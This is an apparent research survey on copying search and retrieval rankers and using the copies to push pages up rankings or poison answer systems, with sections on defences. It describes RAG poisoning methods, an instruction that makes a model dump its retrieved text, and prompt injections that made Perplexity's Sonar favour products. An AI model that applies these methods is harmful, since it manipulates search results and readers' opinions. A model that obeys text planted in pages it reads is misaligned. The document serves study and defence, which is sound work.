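An outsider can buy results from a company such as SerpApi instead of collecting them. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) describes SerpApi as a business with about 42 staff that sends Google automated searches disguised as ordinary ones and sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber and Perplexity.

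Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. The suit concerned SearchGuard, which Google uses to block automated visitors. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed every claim on 20 July 2026. She ruled that SearchGuard does not protect copyrighted work in the way the law requires. Google could not refile its claims over results that contain no copyrighted work, but it could amend the others.

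Google's amended complaint focused on licensed content that appears in its results. SerpApi (2026) replied that Google hadn't plausibly shown that any copyright owner had authorised it to use SearchGuard to protect that owner's work. The judge dismissed the amended complaint on 9 November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, explains that Google had until 30 November to amend it again, or the dismissal would become final.

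The judge ruled only that Google had failed to support its claims under this particular law, not that SerpApi's scraping is lawful. In a separate suit brought by Reddit, however, a court treated SearchGuard as a valid access control and let a claim proceed that SerpApi traffics in tools for bypassing it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). So far, Google's technical measures have limited the supply of results more than its lawsuit has.

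### What the 2024 leak revealed

An attacker can also learn about a ranker without collecting result lists. In May 2024, search-marketing specialists published internal Google API documentation that had become public by mistake. It described more than 14,000 attributes that Google's systems can store about pages, sites, links and clicks. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated or incomplete.

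The documents don't include the weight of each attribute or show which ones the current ranking uses, so nobody could rebuild the ranker from them. They are more useful as a warning about the copies described so far, which use only the query and the page's text. Suppose a large outdoor retailer ranks first for "waterproof boots" because many sites link to it and many searchers click on it. A text-only copy has no data on links or clicks, so it can only attribute the ranking to the retailer's wording, and the boot seller who imitates that wording might gain nothing.

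A better copy would include the other attributes as inputs. An attacker can estimate some of them, such as the number of links to a page, from commercial databases, but Google's records of what people click on are private.

### Data that a court ordered Google to share

Some of those records may reach Google's competitors. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in United States v. Google that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government then asked the court to make Google share much of its search data with rivals. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified in April 2025 that sharing on that scale would let others reverse-engineer its technology. Google also argued that spammers could exploit the information if it leaked.

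In September 2025, Mehta granted a narrower version of the request. Google must give qualified competitors a list of the pages in its index, with a spam score for each page and the dates Google first saw and last crawled it. The order leaves out the popularity and quality measures the government also wanted, but it includes user data behind two parts of Google's ranking, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue records what people searched for, what they saw and what they did next. RankEmbed turns queries and documents into vectors, as the dense retrievers in the experiments do.

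For imitation, the user data matters more than the list of pages. A rival could use it to train a ranker on much of the same evidence that Google uses, which would probably produce a closer copy than training on result lists alone. The spam score would matter more to a site owner, who could look for changes that lower it. The order covers only competitors that meet its conditions, so the boot seller has no right to the user data or the spam score and would benefit only from a leak. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing during the appeal.

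### Who can still collect enough

One seller can still collect 600 pages by hand, but in *EMPRA*'s tests a copy trained on 200 queries was about as useful as a free public ranker. The seller would gain more from a copy trained on thousands of queries, but building one now requires proxies, repeated collection and checks for false results.

Companies that already track rankings are much better able to collect enough results. Nozzle's second study alone drew on 248 million results pages, and even after 16 September most of the results it checked answered the whole query. An attacker who bought result lists from before September 2026 would avoid nearly all the false results, but would copy an older version of the ranker.

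Smaller services can be easier to collect from. Suppose an online shop shows 48 products per page. One page load then gives 1,128 pairs, and collecting the top 29 results for 6,837 queries takes 6,837 loads instead of 20,511. The product descriptions are on the same site, so the attacker doesn't have to download them from thousands of other sites. Many site-search services also return results through an open API, which saves the attacker from extracting them from web pages.

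Retrieval services that supply documents to a language model can be open too, but they return short lists. Wei and colleagues' method for extending a list of ten takes 11 submissions per query, or about 75,000 for 6,837 queries. That would be a tiny part of Google's traffic but could stand out in the logs of a small service with a few thousand searches a day.

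## What happens against a full search pipeline or a live service?

Suppose the boot seller has trained a copy of the reranker and found a sentence that lifts the page from rank 80 to rank 5 on that copy. The seller adds the sentence to the top of the page and publishes it. The engine has to visit the page again and index the new text, and a spam filter may demote the page or drop it. If the system splits long pages into parts, called chunks, it ranks each chunk separately, and only one contains the new sentence. The first-stage retriever must select that chunk, or the whole page if it isn't split, before the reranker reads any of it. The engine may then weigh the reranker's score against links and clicks. The company may also have changed the ranker by that time.

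Researchers have tested some of these steps in the laboratory, but rarely more than two or three together.

| Obstacle | What it can do to the boot page | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-indexing delay | The ranker may change before the engine reads the new text | No test found |
| Spam filter | Demote or remove the page | Only with a laboratory spam score |
| Chunking | Separate the edit from the rest of the page | Yes, with mixed results |
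| First-stage retrieval | Leave the page out of the candidates | Yes |
| Reranking after retrieval | Push the page back down | Yes |
| Links and clicks | Outweigh the gain from the text | No test found |
| Changes to the ranker or the collection | Make the edit less effective | Yes, in a simulation |

### Indexing delay, links and clicks

In the experiments, the victim ranks an edited document as soon as the attacker finishes it. On a real engine, the copy gets older while the seller works and waits. Suppose collecting the lists, training the copy and getting the new page indexed take a month. DemandSphere has logged about one Google update every two months. If updates come at random at that rate, there is roughly a 40% chance of at least one during that month.

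The victim models in these experiments also score a document by its text alone. Suppose a search engine gives half the weight to text and half to links and clicks, with each score between 0 and 1. The edit raises the boot page's text score from 0.3 to 0.9, but its score for links and clicks is 0.1 because few sites link to it. Its total rises from 0.20 to 0.50. A large retailer with 0.7 for text and 0.9 for links and clicks has a total of 0.80 and stays ahead. These weights are invented, and Google's are unknown, but any weight on other signals makes a higher text score count for less than it does in the experiments.

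### Spam scores

Two teams ran their adversarial documents through the same type of spam detector, a 2009 method that scores each page for overused search words and flags pages above a threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested RELEVANT, their attack on groups of related queries, against a detector. At the strictest threshold, the detector flagged 38.3% of the pages with RELEVANT's five-word triggers, 46.2% of those with PAT's, and 80.2% of those with five words taken straight from the queries. At the loosest threshold, it flagged 6.4%, 8.0% and 24.7%. So an imitation model helps an attacker get past this detector, which partly answers the objection that pasting in the query works just as well. But the team gives no figures for unedited pages, so we don't know how many honest pages each threshold would wrongly flag.

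*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did include unedited documents. It comes from a different group than IDEM, and its attack also uses PAT triggers. At a middle threshold, the detector flagged 24.8% of the paper's adversarial documents and 7.2% of the clean ones. The adversarial documents were more than three times as likely to be flagged, although the paper describes the difference as minimal. The detector flagged 98.0% of the documents from PoisonedRAG, an attack that puts the whole question into the text.

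Neither team tested a filter that a search company uses. A modern filter could also consider the site's history, its links and how suddenly a page has changed.

### Splitting pages into chunks

Chunking is standard in answer systems, which retrieve documents and pass them to a language model to write a reply. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists chunk sizes for several commercial tools. Google's Agent Search limits chunks to 500 tokens by default, Microsoft's Azure AI Search recommends 512, and Google's RAG Engine uses 1,024. A 1,100-word web page has about 1,500 tokens, so it would fill about three 500-token chunks.

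Chunking should affect the attacks differently. A 12-word sentence from IDEM makes up about 1% of the page but 3% of the chunk that contains it, so chunking might even help IDEM. It would spread PRADA's 50 synonyms over three chunks, with about 17 in each. The published tests of chunking don't include either attack.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that plant a false answer in an answer system's collection. It compares a system that only retrieves documents with one that splits them into chunks, then retrieves and reranks the chunks. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to questions from Natural Questions.

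| Attack | Retriever only | Chunking, retriever and reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

CRCP, the team's own attack, generates text that a stand-in reranker also scores highly. It shifts the chunk boundaries at random during the search so that the text doesn't depend on one way of splitting the document. Removing the reranker's score from the objective lowered the attack's success rate from 92.2% to 55.8%.

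Nie and colleagues measured the effect of splitting documents into chunks by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's. With their smallest chunks, the median ratio was 0.30 to 0.34 for the three older attacks and 0.81 for CRCP.

However, those chunks were only 128 to 512 characters long, and 512 characters is about 130 tokens, roughly a quarter of the smallest commercial setting above. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, splitting documents into 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap did not weaken a different attack, but many of the documents were short enough to fit into one chunk. The sharp fall in the table also combines the effects of chunking and reranking, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

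The evidence on reranking seems to conflict too. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reranker did little to stop false answers. Its attack succeeded on 78% of questions with a reranker and 88% without one, while the next best attack stayed at about 55%. The results probably conflict because *Confundo*'s reranker only reordered entries that the language model would read anyway, while the reranker in the other test also decided which chunks to discard. A shopper sees the order directly, so the boot seller would lose out with either kind of reranker.

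### SilentRetrieval on five other retrievers

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested whether documents written using one retriever also work on others, including commercial ones. The attacker adds one new passage to the collection for each target question, again to make an answer system give a false answer.

The attack starts from the passage that already ranks first for the question, cut or extended to about 100 tokens. The first stage changes its words to increase

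sim(E(q), E(d)) − 0.1 × max(0, PPL(d) − 50),

where sim is the similarity between the vectors of the question and the passage, and PPL is the passage's perplexity. A passage with a perplexity of 55 therefore loses 0.5 from its score. About 95% of the ordinary passages in the collection have a perplexity below 50.

At each step, the method uses gradients to find the three most influential positions and ten possible replacements for each. It then changes all three words together, because a new noun may need a new adjective or verb. It keeps the five best combinations and rejects any result with a perplexity over 50. In the second stage, a language model continues the passage with a sentence that states the false answer. Each document takes about 15 minutes.

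Qian wrote the passages using Contriever, a public dense retriever, and then ranked them with five other retrievers. The test used 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and a collection of 361,000 Wikipedia passages.

| Retriever that ranked the passages | In the top ten | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, used for the writing | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
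| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere's embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |
| Average of the five | 64.7% | 39.3% |

This is transfer without imitation, since the surrogate is a public model that wasn't trained on any of the victims' results. Tamber and colleagues showed that a Cohere embedding model can be copied for less than $300. Using such a copy as the surrogate might raise the 57.2%, but Qian didn't try it.

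Qian built a new index for each commercial model, using the same collection, which already contained the poisoned passages. OpenAI's and Cohere's models only supplied the vectors, so this was also not an attack on a deployed service. The passages didn't have to get past a crawler, a moderator or a spam filter, and no company's search product ranked them.

These results are hard to compare with the seller's problem because the attack started from the top passage. An untouched copy of that passage would reach Contriever's top ten almost every time, and would probably do well on the other retrievers too. The 64.7% measures how often a good passage keeps a high rank after the attacker changes it, not how often a poor page climbs. In a separate test that is more relevant to the seller, the attack reached Contriever's top ten about 79% of the time when it started from a random passage on the right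 topic, and about 63% when it started from a random passage of any kind. Qian doesn't report how those passages did on the other retrievers.

The optimised passages also reached the top ten in exactly 84.6% of cases whether they contained no false sentence, a stock one or a generated one. Qian attributes the identical rates to the three versions sharing the same optimised text, but an extra sentence should still change a few ranks. When Qian added a generated sentence to the original top passages without optimising them first, only 38.2% stayed in the top ten. If the retrieval test left the sentence out, the hit rates are probably too high.

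### The same passages in a longer pipeline

Qian also added stages to the pipeline. A hybrid retriever combines the dense retriever with BM25, and a small MiniLM cross-encoder then reranks the results.

| Pipeline | In the top five | In the top ten | False answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever alone | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Contriever and reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid retrieval | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
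| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

Each added stage removed some of the attack passages, but two thirds still reached the top ten of the full pipeline. Larger rerankers removed slightly more. When Qian included the reranker's score in the search for words, the share reaching the top ten of the full pipeline rose from 67.3% to 71.6%.

These figures are for Contriever, the retriever that guided the writing. Qian didn't test the longer pipeline with the other five retrievers. If the extra stages removed the same proportion of passages with those retrievers, the average would fall from 64.7% to about 51%.

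The multi-view attack did far worse after reranking. Only about 2% of the mixed web pages it had brought into the candidate set reached the top ten. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the pages' starting points probably explain much of the gap. Qian's passages began as the best match for the question, so a reranker was likely to score them highly. The multi-view pages began outside the candidate set and had little in their favour except a better vector. The boot page is on topic and starts at rank 80, so it falls somewhere between these cases.

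A larger collection also makes the attack harder, because more passages compete for the same ten places. The share of poisoned passages that reached the top ten fell from 86.4% in a collection of 100,000 passages to 74.2% in one of 21 million. The share of false answers fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%. The last doubling in the experiment, from 10 to 21 million passages, brought a drop of 3.6 percentage points, so there is no sign that the decline is levelling off, and a web search engine's index is far larger still.

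The seller also can't control how people phrase their searches. When Qian optimised each passage for two related questions, 76.3% reached the top ten, compared with 58.4% for five questions. Hu and colleagues found that rewording the questions cut the success of earlier attacks by another 40% to 50%. Their own attack lost only 7%, because they had trained it on reworded questions.

### When the ranker or the collection changes

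To test an attacker who keeps the imitation model up to date, Liu and colleagues simulated a collection that grows or shrinks and an engine that retrains its ranker against documents that suddenly rise in rank. These simulations also show how well the attacks hold up under such changes.

Each target page started at an average rank of 95 to 100 across a group of 20 related queries. The table shows the average number of places gained on MS MARCO after the last update, with the share of pages in the top ten in brackets.

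| Attack | No change | Growing collection | Shrinking collection | Ranker retrained against climbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five query words | 32.6 (4.3%) | 30.1 (3.9%) | 46.2 (10.1%) | 7.2 (0%) |
| PAT | 21.6 (1.3%) | 18.3 (0.9%) | 32.8 (4.5%) | 8.6 (0%) |
| PRADA | 16.9 (0.4%) | 14.0 (0.3%) | 26.9 (1.6%) | 5.8 (0%) |
| RELEVANT, synonyms | 27.8 (1.5%) | 24.3 (0.9%) | 40.2 (8.9%) | 11.0 (0.3%) |
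| RELEVANT, trigger | 36.7 (6.5%) | 34.2 (3.2%) | 55.3 (15.8%) | 17.4 (0.8%) |

New documents lowered the attacked pages by only two to four places, but halved the share of RELEVANT's trigger pages in the top ten. The attacks worked better when the collection was shrinking, probably because the attacked pages had fewer good competitors.

Retraining the ranker reduced the attacks' gains the most. RELEVANT's trigger lost more than half of its average gain, and almost none of its pages stayed in the top ten. The query words lost more than three quarters of their gain. Because they were the only edit in the table that stayed the same throughout, they are the best evidence of what happens to a page left unchanged after publication.

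For the other attacks, the experiment shows what an attacker can achieve by collecting new lists and revising the attack after every update, but not how long an old trigger keeps working. The simulated engine also had an unusually reliable way to spot attacks, because it treated pages that climbed quickly as suspicious, and most of those in the experiment really were attacks. On the real web, a page may climb 20 places because its owner improved it or because its topic is in the news.

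In the unchanged setting, letting RELEVANT use the victim itself instead of the copy raised the trigger's average gain only from 36.7 to 37.2 places, so the copy's imperfections were not the main limit on the gain.

### Copying the retriever inside an answer system

An answer system's retriever is harder to copy because the user sees a written reply instead of a ranked list. In FlippedRAG, the attacker gets around this by sending a normal question followed by an instruction to reproduce all of the retrieved text. If the language model follows the instruction, its reply contains the documents that the retriever ranked highest.

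Chen and colleagues used those documents as positive examples. They took negative examples from lower in the retrieved text and from the rest of the collection, which the attacker can partly read because it comes from public websites. They started with a BERT ranker already trained on MS MARCO and trained it into the surrogate with the same kind of loss used for the earlier copies of dense retrievers.

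The attacker wants to change the opinion expressed in the system's answers to a controversial question, such as whether abortion should be legal. The attacker picks three to ten existing documents that argue for the desired side and puts a 15-token PAT trigger in front of each, without having to write any false statements. If the retriever then returns mostly those documents, the language model will tend to summarise only that side of the debate.

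The victims were answer systems built for the study with LangChain, a common toolkit, and a collection of about 500,000 documents. Each system passed the top three documents to the language model. After training, the surrogate models' top ten results included 57% to 63% of the retrievers' top ten, but the overlap before training isn't reported, so it is unclear how much came from copying.

Comparing attacks with and without imitation is more useful. The table shows how often the attack turned Llama 3's answer towards the side the attacker wanted on 30 topics.

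| Retriever | In favour: no imitation | In favour: imitation | Against: no imitation | Against: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 43.3% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| coCondenser | 23.3% | 43.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| ANCE | 43.3% | 53.3% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 23.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 40.0% |

Imitation helped in all eight comparisons, raising the total number of successful changes from 74 out of 240 (31%) to 103 (43%). Each comparison covers only 30 topics, so a gap of ten percentage points is three topics, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all eight. When the team asked an unattacked system the same question twice, the opinion in its answers changed on 7% to 10% of the topics.

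The manipulated answers also affected readers' opinions. In a controlled study, people rated their support for medical aid in dying from 1 to 7. Support averaged 4.70 among those who saw normal answers and 2.66 among those who saw manipulated ones.

Attacking through a copy still wasn't consistently the most effective method. PoisonedRAG, which doesn't copy the retriever but inserts the question into new documents written by a language model, changed 56.7% of the answers in favour and 66.7% against. FlippedRAG changed 63.3% and 53.3% in the same comparison, although the paper gives the first figure as 53.3% elsewhere. The advantage of using a copy is again that the documents look less like spam.

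Hu and colleagues later re-tested FlippedRAG on a system that split documents into chunks of 128 tokens. Without an attack, a classifier rated 6% of the answers to controversial questions as negative in tone. FlippedRAG and a related attack raised this to at most 10%, while Confundo, which uses public retrievers as stand-ins and never queries the victim, raised it to 60%. The result suggests that FlippedRAG is fragile, but its original tests did not measure tone, and an answer can argue against something in a neutral tone. The re-test also used one poisoned text per question by default, while FlippedRAG used at least three.

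*The Silent Saboteur* (2025) trains a surrogate to copy a hidden retriever in two steps. The first step teaches the surrogate the general task using results for 6,837 queries, and the second improves its ordering of the top results using only 20 examples. The paper argues that an attacker who already has a good base model needs very few examples from the victim. It also treats several thousand queries as feasible to collect, which is more plausible for a small answer system than for Google.

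### Tests on real products

FlippedRAG's test on a real product covered only the first step of the attack, which is collecting data to train an imitation model. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT, with web search switched on, to repeat the text it had retrieved. It did so word for word, and the text matched the linked web pages. This suggests that an outsider could have collected training data from ChatGPT at that time. The team didn't train a copy of ChatGPT's retriever or try to change what ChatGPT retrieved or said.

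Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, went further with a live service, but they used a different kind of attack, called prompt injection. They inserted instructions telling the language model to recommend a particular product first. The attack works when the model treats text in a web page as a command, so the page doesn't have to become more relevant to the query.

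One experiment used real product pages from 50 categories, with eight products in each, to test whether one product per category could be promoted. A language model wrote an instruction, was given the product's resulting rank from a test model, and wrote improved versions. The best versions went on to the next round. With GPT-4 Turbo as the test model, the product rose by an average of 5.0 places out of eight, or 83% of the distance to first place.

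The live test reused the instructions that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, with each one inserted 15 times into a copy of the product's page. The researchers put the pages on their own web server under random names and asked Sonar Large Online, a model from the answer-engine company Perplexity, to read the links and recommend a product. The promoted products rose by 2.9 places on average, or 54% of the distance to the top.

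The attack transferred from GPT-4 Turbo to Perplexity's Sonar, a commercial product with hidden internals, but Pfrommer and colleagues didn't train GPT-4 Turbo to imitate Perplexity. They also gave Sonar the addresses of all the pages, so it didn't have to find them among millions of others. They saw similar behaviour in Perplexity's full search tool but couldn't measure it. The models are from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

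The table separates the use of a trained copy from the part that a real product played.

| Study | Trained a copy of the victim? | What the attacker added | What the real product did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, but only of their own systems | PAT triggers | ChatGPT repeated the text it had retrieved |
| Qian | No | Rewritten passages with a false claim | OpenAI's and Cohere's models supplied vectors |
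| Hu and colleagues | No | Short texts from a trained writer | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers in a laboratory system |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | No | Instructions to the language model | Perplexity's Sonar read supplied pages and ranked products |

None of these studies trained a surrogate on a major web search engine and then used it to change that engine's rankings, and a limited search found no other study that did. This doesn't show such an attack would fail, because researchers have good reasons not to tamper with a public search engine, and someone who did it for profit would have no reason to publish.

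A researcher could test this carefully without harming other sites by publishing many pairs of similar pages on new websites. One page in each pair would contain a trigger generated with an imitation model, and the other would contain an ordinary sentence of the same length. The researcher would then compare their ranks over several months. A third group of pages, with the query pasted in, would show whether the trigger works better than this simpler method, which requires no imitation model.

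## What defences work against copying and against transferred documents?

The boot seller needs thousands of result lists to train a good copy, so a search engine can start by making them harder to collect. If the seller gets the lists anyway, the engine can still try to detect the edited page, or use a ranker whose results don't change so easily with small edits.

### Limits on searches and results

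A rate limit makes copying slower. Chen and colleagues' best copy would take 20,511 page loads on a site that shows ten results per page. With a limit of 200 loads a day per account, one account would need 103 days, but ten accounts would need only about ten days. A much lower limit would start to block honest customers.

The engine could also look for suspicious queries. Researchers have built detectors that flag queries unlike a classifier's normal inputs (one of these defences is, confusingly, also called PRADA). Zhang and Chen (2023), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, argue that attackers can easily evade such detectors by changing their query patterns, and that real users of a recommender behave so irregularly that abnormal queries are hard to define. Search engines have the same problem, because popular, ordinary searches are also good training data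 for a copy. SentAttack submits whole documents as queries, which would be easier to spot.

Shorter lists give the attacker less to learn from. Cutting a list from 29 results to 10 removes 89% of the training pairs, though it also makes honest users load more pages. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that copies trained only on the order of results are often unstable or overfitted. But *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) describes attacks on recommenders that make up for short lists by building each new query from earlier results. *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a method that learns more from each list by correcting the copy wherever it ranks an item higher or lower than the victim does.

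### Lists that mislead the copy

Zhang and Chen's own defence, GRO, changes what the attacker learns from each list. The owner trains the recommender alongside a "student" model, which stands in for the attacker's copy and learns from the recommender's lists. GRO computes which changes to the lists would raise the student's loss, and trains the recommender to shift its lists in that direction while still predicting what users want.

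A ranked list can't change by small amounts, so GRO turns it into a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each item. If item 3 is in first place, the first row has a 1 in column 3 and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the student's loss then shows which item would raise that loss most at each position. For first place, this is typically an item that the student scores very low. The same item may come up for several positions, so GRO can't use the result as a list. Instead, it adds a swap loss,

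L_swap = (1/k) × Σ max(0, s(aᵢ) − s(a′ᵢ) + m), summed over the k positions,

where aᵢ is the item now at position i, a′ᵢ is the item that the gradient picks for that position, s is the recommender's own score and m is a margin. The full loss is

L = L_target + L_student + λ · L_swap.

L_target penalises wrong predictions of what users choose next, L_student trains the student, and λ sets how hard the recommender tries to mislead it.

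Zhang and Chen tested GRO on two sets of film ratings and one set of data from the video-game shop Steam. The attacker sent 3,000 invented user histories and received 100 ranked items for each. On the film data, GRO did less damage to the recommender than shuffling or reversing its lists, and it produced the least accurate copies. On Steam, copies made from shuffled or reversed lists matched or beat the original. GRO did weaken the copy, though it seemed to reduce the recommender's accuracy slightly more than the simpler methods did. It also worked when the copy had a different architecture from the student. Reversing the lists protected one film recommender about as well as GRO against 1,000 queries, but failed against 5,000.

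These results have little bearing on the boot seller, because Zhang and Chen measured how well the copy predicts users' choices, not how well it predicts the site's rankings. If GRO makes the recommender rank some items oddly and the copy learns to do the same, the copy gets worse at predicting users' choices but still predicts the site's rankings well. They also didn't test attacks developed on the copies.

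Any defence that alters the lists faces a similar problem. If the site swaps two neighbouring results at random on 30% of page loads, an attacker who loads the page nine times and takes the majority order will be wrong only 10% of the time. If the site always makes the same change, repeated loading won't reveal the original order, but the attacker doesn't need it, because the changed list is the ranking that readers see and so the one the attacker wants to copy.

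An earlier paper on machine translation, *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace and colleagues, 2020), did measure how its defence affected attacks. Wallace and colleagues had copied the live translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. One of their attacks changed a few words of the input to reverse the meaning of a word in the translation. Between 12% and 23% of the examples that fooled a copy this way also fooled the real service.

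In this defence, the translator produces 100 alternative translations of each sentence and discards those too different from its first choice. It then uses ten saved versions of a similar model as stand-ins for the attacker's copy, to estimate how training on each remaining translation would change that copy. It returns the translation that would divert the copy's training the most. The table uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely two translations match.

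| Minimum match with the original translation | Match between copy and victim | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Even the strongest setting let through 27% of the attacks. Without any copying, 11.5% of attacks transferred between two models trained on separate halves of the data. Taking that as a rough baseline, the defence prevented between a fifth and two fifths of the extra attacks that copying made possible. In one setting, the translator's own quality fell from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU, while the copy's fell from 34.5 to 32.7. To do something similar, a search engine would have to draw up many lists of nearly equal quality for every search and work out which would mislead a copy most.

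Watermarks plant a recognisable pattern in the victim's outputs, which is meant to prove afterwards that someone stole the model. They don't prevent copying, and *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* warns that an attacker can prune watermarks that the model has merely memorised. The boot seller would also never release the copy, so the search engine would have nothing to check for a watermark.

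Even a perfect defence against copying would not stop attacks that use a public ranker or paste the query into a page. *D-ADD* (2025), on stealing image classifiers, similarly points out that an attacker with enough data like the victim's training data does not need to copy the model. The search engine therefore also has to defend against the edited pages.

### Spam scores and false alarms

In Order-Disorder, Liu and colleagues ran 50 passages per attack through a spam detector that looks for overused words. The table shows the share of passages it flagged at four thresholds.

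| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted query | 28% | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| PAT trigger | 4% | 14% | 42% | 86% |

At 0.20, the detector catches most of the pasted queries but misses most of the triggers. At 0.10, it catches nearly all of both. A detector that flagged every page would catch all of both, so an operator deciding whether to use 0.10 would also need to know how many ordinary pages it flags. Liu and colleagues don't report that figure.

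The false-alarm rate matters so much because most pages are clean. Suppose an index holds a million pages, and 1,000 of them contain triggers. At the rates from the FlippedRAG experiments, where 24.8% of adversarial documents and 7.2% of clean ones were flagged, a detector would catch 248 of the 1,000 manipulated pages but also flag about 71,900 clean ones. Only about one flagged page in 290 would be a real attack. The detector's score might still be useful as one signal among many, but not as a reason to remove a page.

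PRADA's synonyms are harder to detect than pasted or repeated query words. In a 2022 test on web documents, a detector with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.08 flagged 7.1% of PRADA's documents at the loosest threshold and 19.2% at the strictest. At those same two thresholds, it flagged 81.0% and 99.4% of documents with repeated query words. Bigdeli and colleagues used the same type of detector in 2026 with thresholds from 0.40 to 0.70, so the numbers from different papers can't be compared directly.

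Bigdeli and colleagues compared attacked documents with unedited ones, and excluded thresholds that would wrongly flag many unedited documents. In their sample of 100 target documents, the detector flagged CRAFT's versions about as often as the originals. It flagged IDEM's versions more often, and EMPRA's and AttChain's more often still, probably because those two attacks add more words related to the query.

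### Perplexity, grammar and trained detectors

Other filters try to detect text that reads badly. Liu and colleagues found that a perplexity filter could separate real passages from PAT's triggers when the attack ignored fluency. When the attack accounted for fluency, the triggers' perplexity overlapped too much with that of real text for any threshold to work well. Grammar checkers had similar trouble. Grammarly counted 77 problems in the original passages, 98 in those with PAT triggers and 132 in those with the query pasted in.

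Bigdeli and colleagues repeated these checks on the newer attacks. In the table, acceptability is the score from a language model trained to judge whether a text sounds like normal English. CRAFT refers to the version built on Llama 3.3.

| Documents | Perplexity | Grammar errors | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 118.4 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 135.3 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
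| PAT | 54.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 43.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 40.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| AttChain | 46.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT | 42.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Perplexity can be used to detect documents from PRADA and Brittle-BERT, but those from IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT have lower perplexity on average than the originals, so a filter for high perplexity would be more likely to remove unaltered pages. The acceptability model did better against some attacks. It let through only 4% of Brittle-BERT's documents, and it caught many more of EMPRA's and AttChain's than of CRAFT's. None of the three measures distinguishes CRAFT's documents from ordinary text.

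Bigdeli and colleagues suggest training a detector on CRAFT's own output, which might pick up patterns that general filters miss. But an attacker who could run the same detector could generate several sentences for a page and use one that passes. If the detector catches 80% of CRAFT's sentences and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That sentence might not be the best one for the ranking, so the detector would still weaken the attack a little.

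They also suggest comparing the scores of independently trained rankers and flagging pages that only one of them places highly. They didn't test this, but their transfer results give an idea of how well it would work. CRAFT got 44.5% of the Easy-5 documents into MiniLM's top ten and 19.0% into RankZephyr's, so at least 255 of the 1,000 documents reached MiniLM's top ten but not RankZephyr's. Comparing MiniLM with DistilRoBERTa or ELECTRA would expose far fewer, because CRAFT gets documents into their top tens almost as often as into MiniLM's.

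Legitimate pages would cause false alarms here too. In Order-Disorder, the copy of BERT-Large shared only 68.4% of MiniLM's top-ten results, so about three in ten legitimate results would look suspicious. An engine could reduce these false alarms by flagging only pages whose rank jumps after an edit on one ranker but not the other.

### Training a ranker to resist attacks

Adversarial training trains the ranker on attacked documents so that it learns to rank them correctly. *RobustMask* compares two versions of this on the 2019 TREC queries. One shifts the word vectors during training in the direction that causes the most errors, and the other trains on documents with PAT triggers. The table gives the share of attacks that got a document into the top ten. *RobustMask* labels these figures "defense success", but its discussion treats them as the attacks' success rates, so lower is better.

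| BERT ranker | Pasted query | Collisions | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained on shifted vectors | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Trained on PAT triggers | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |

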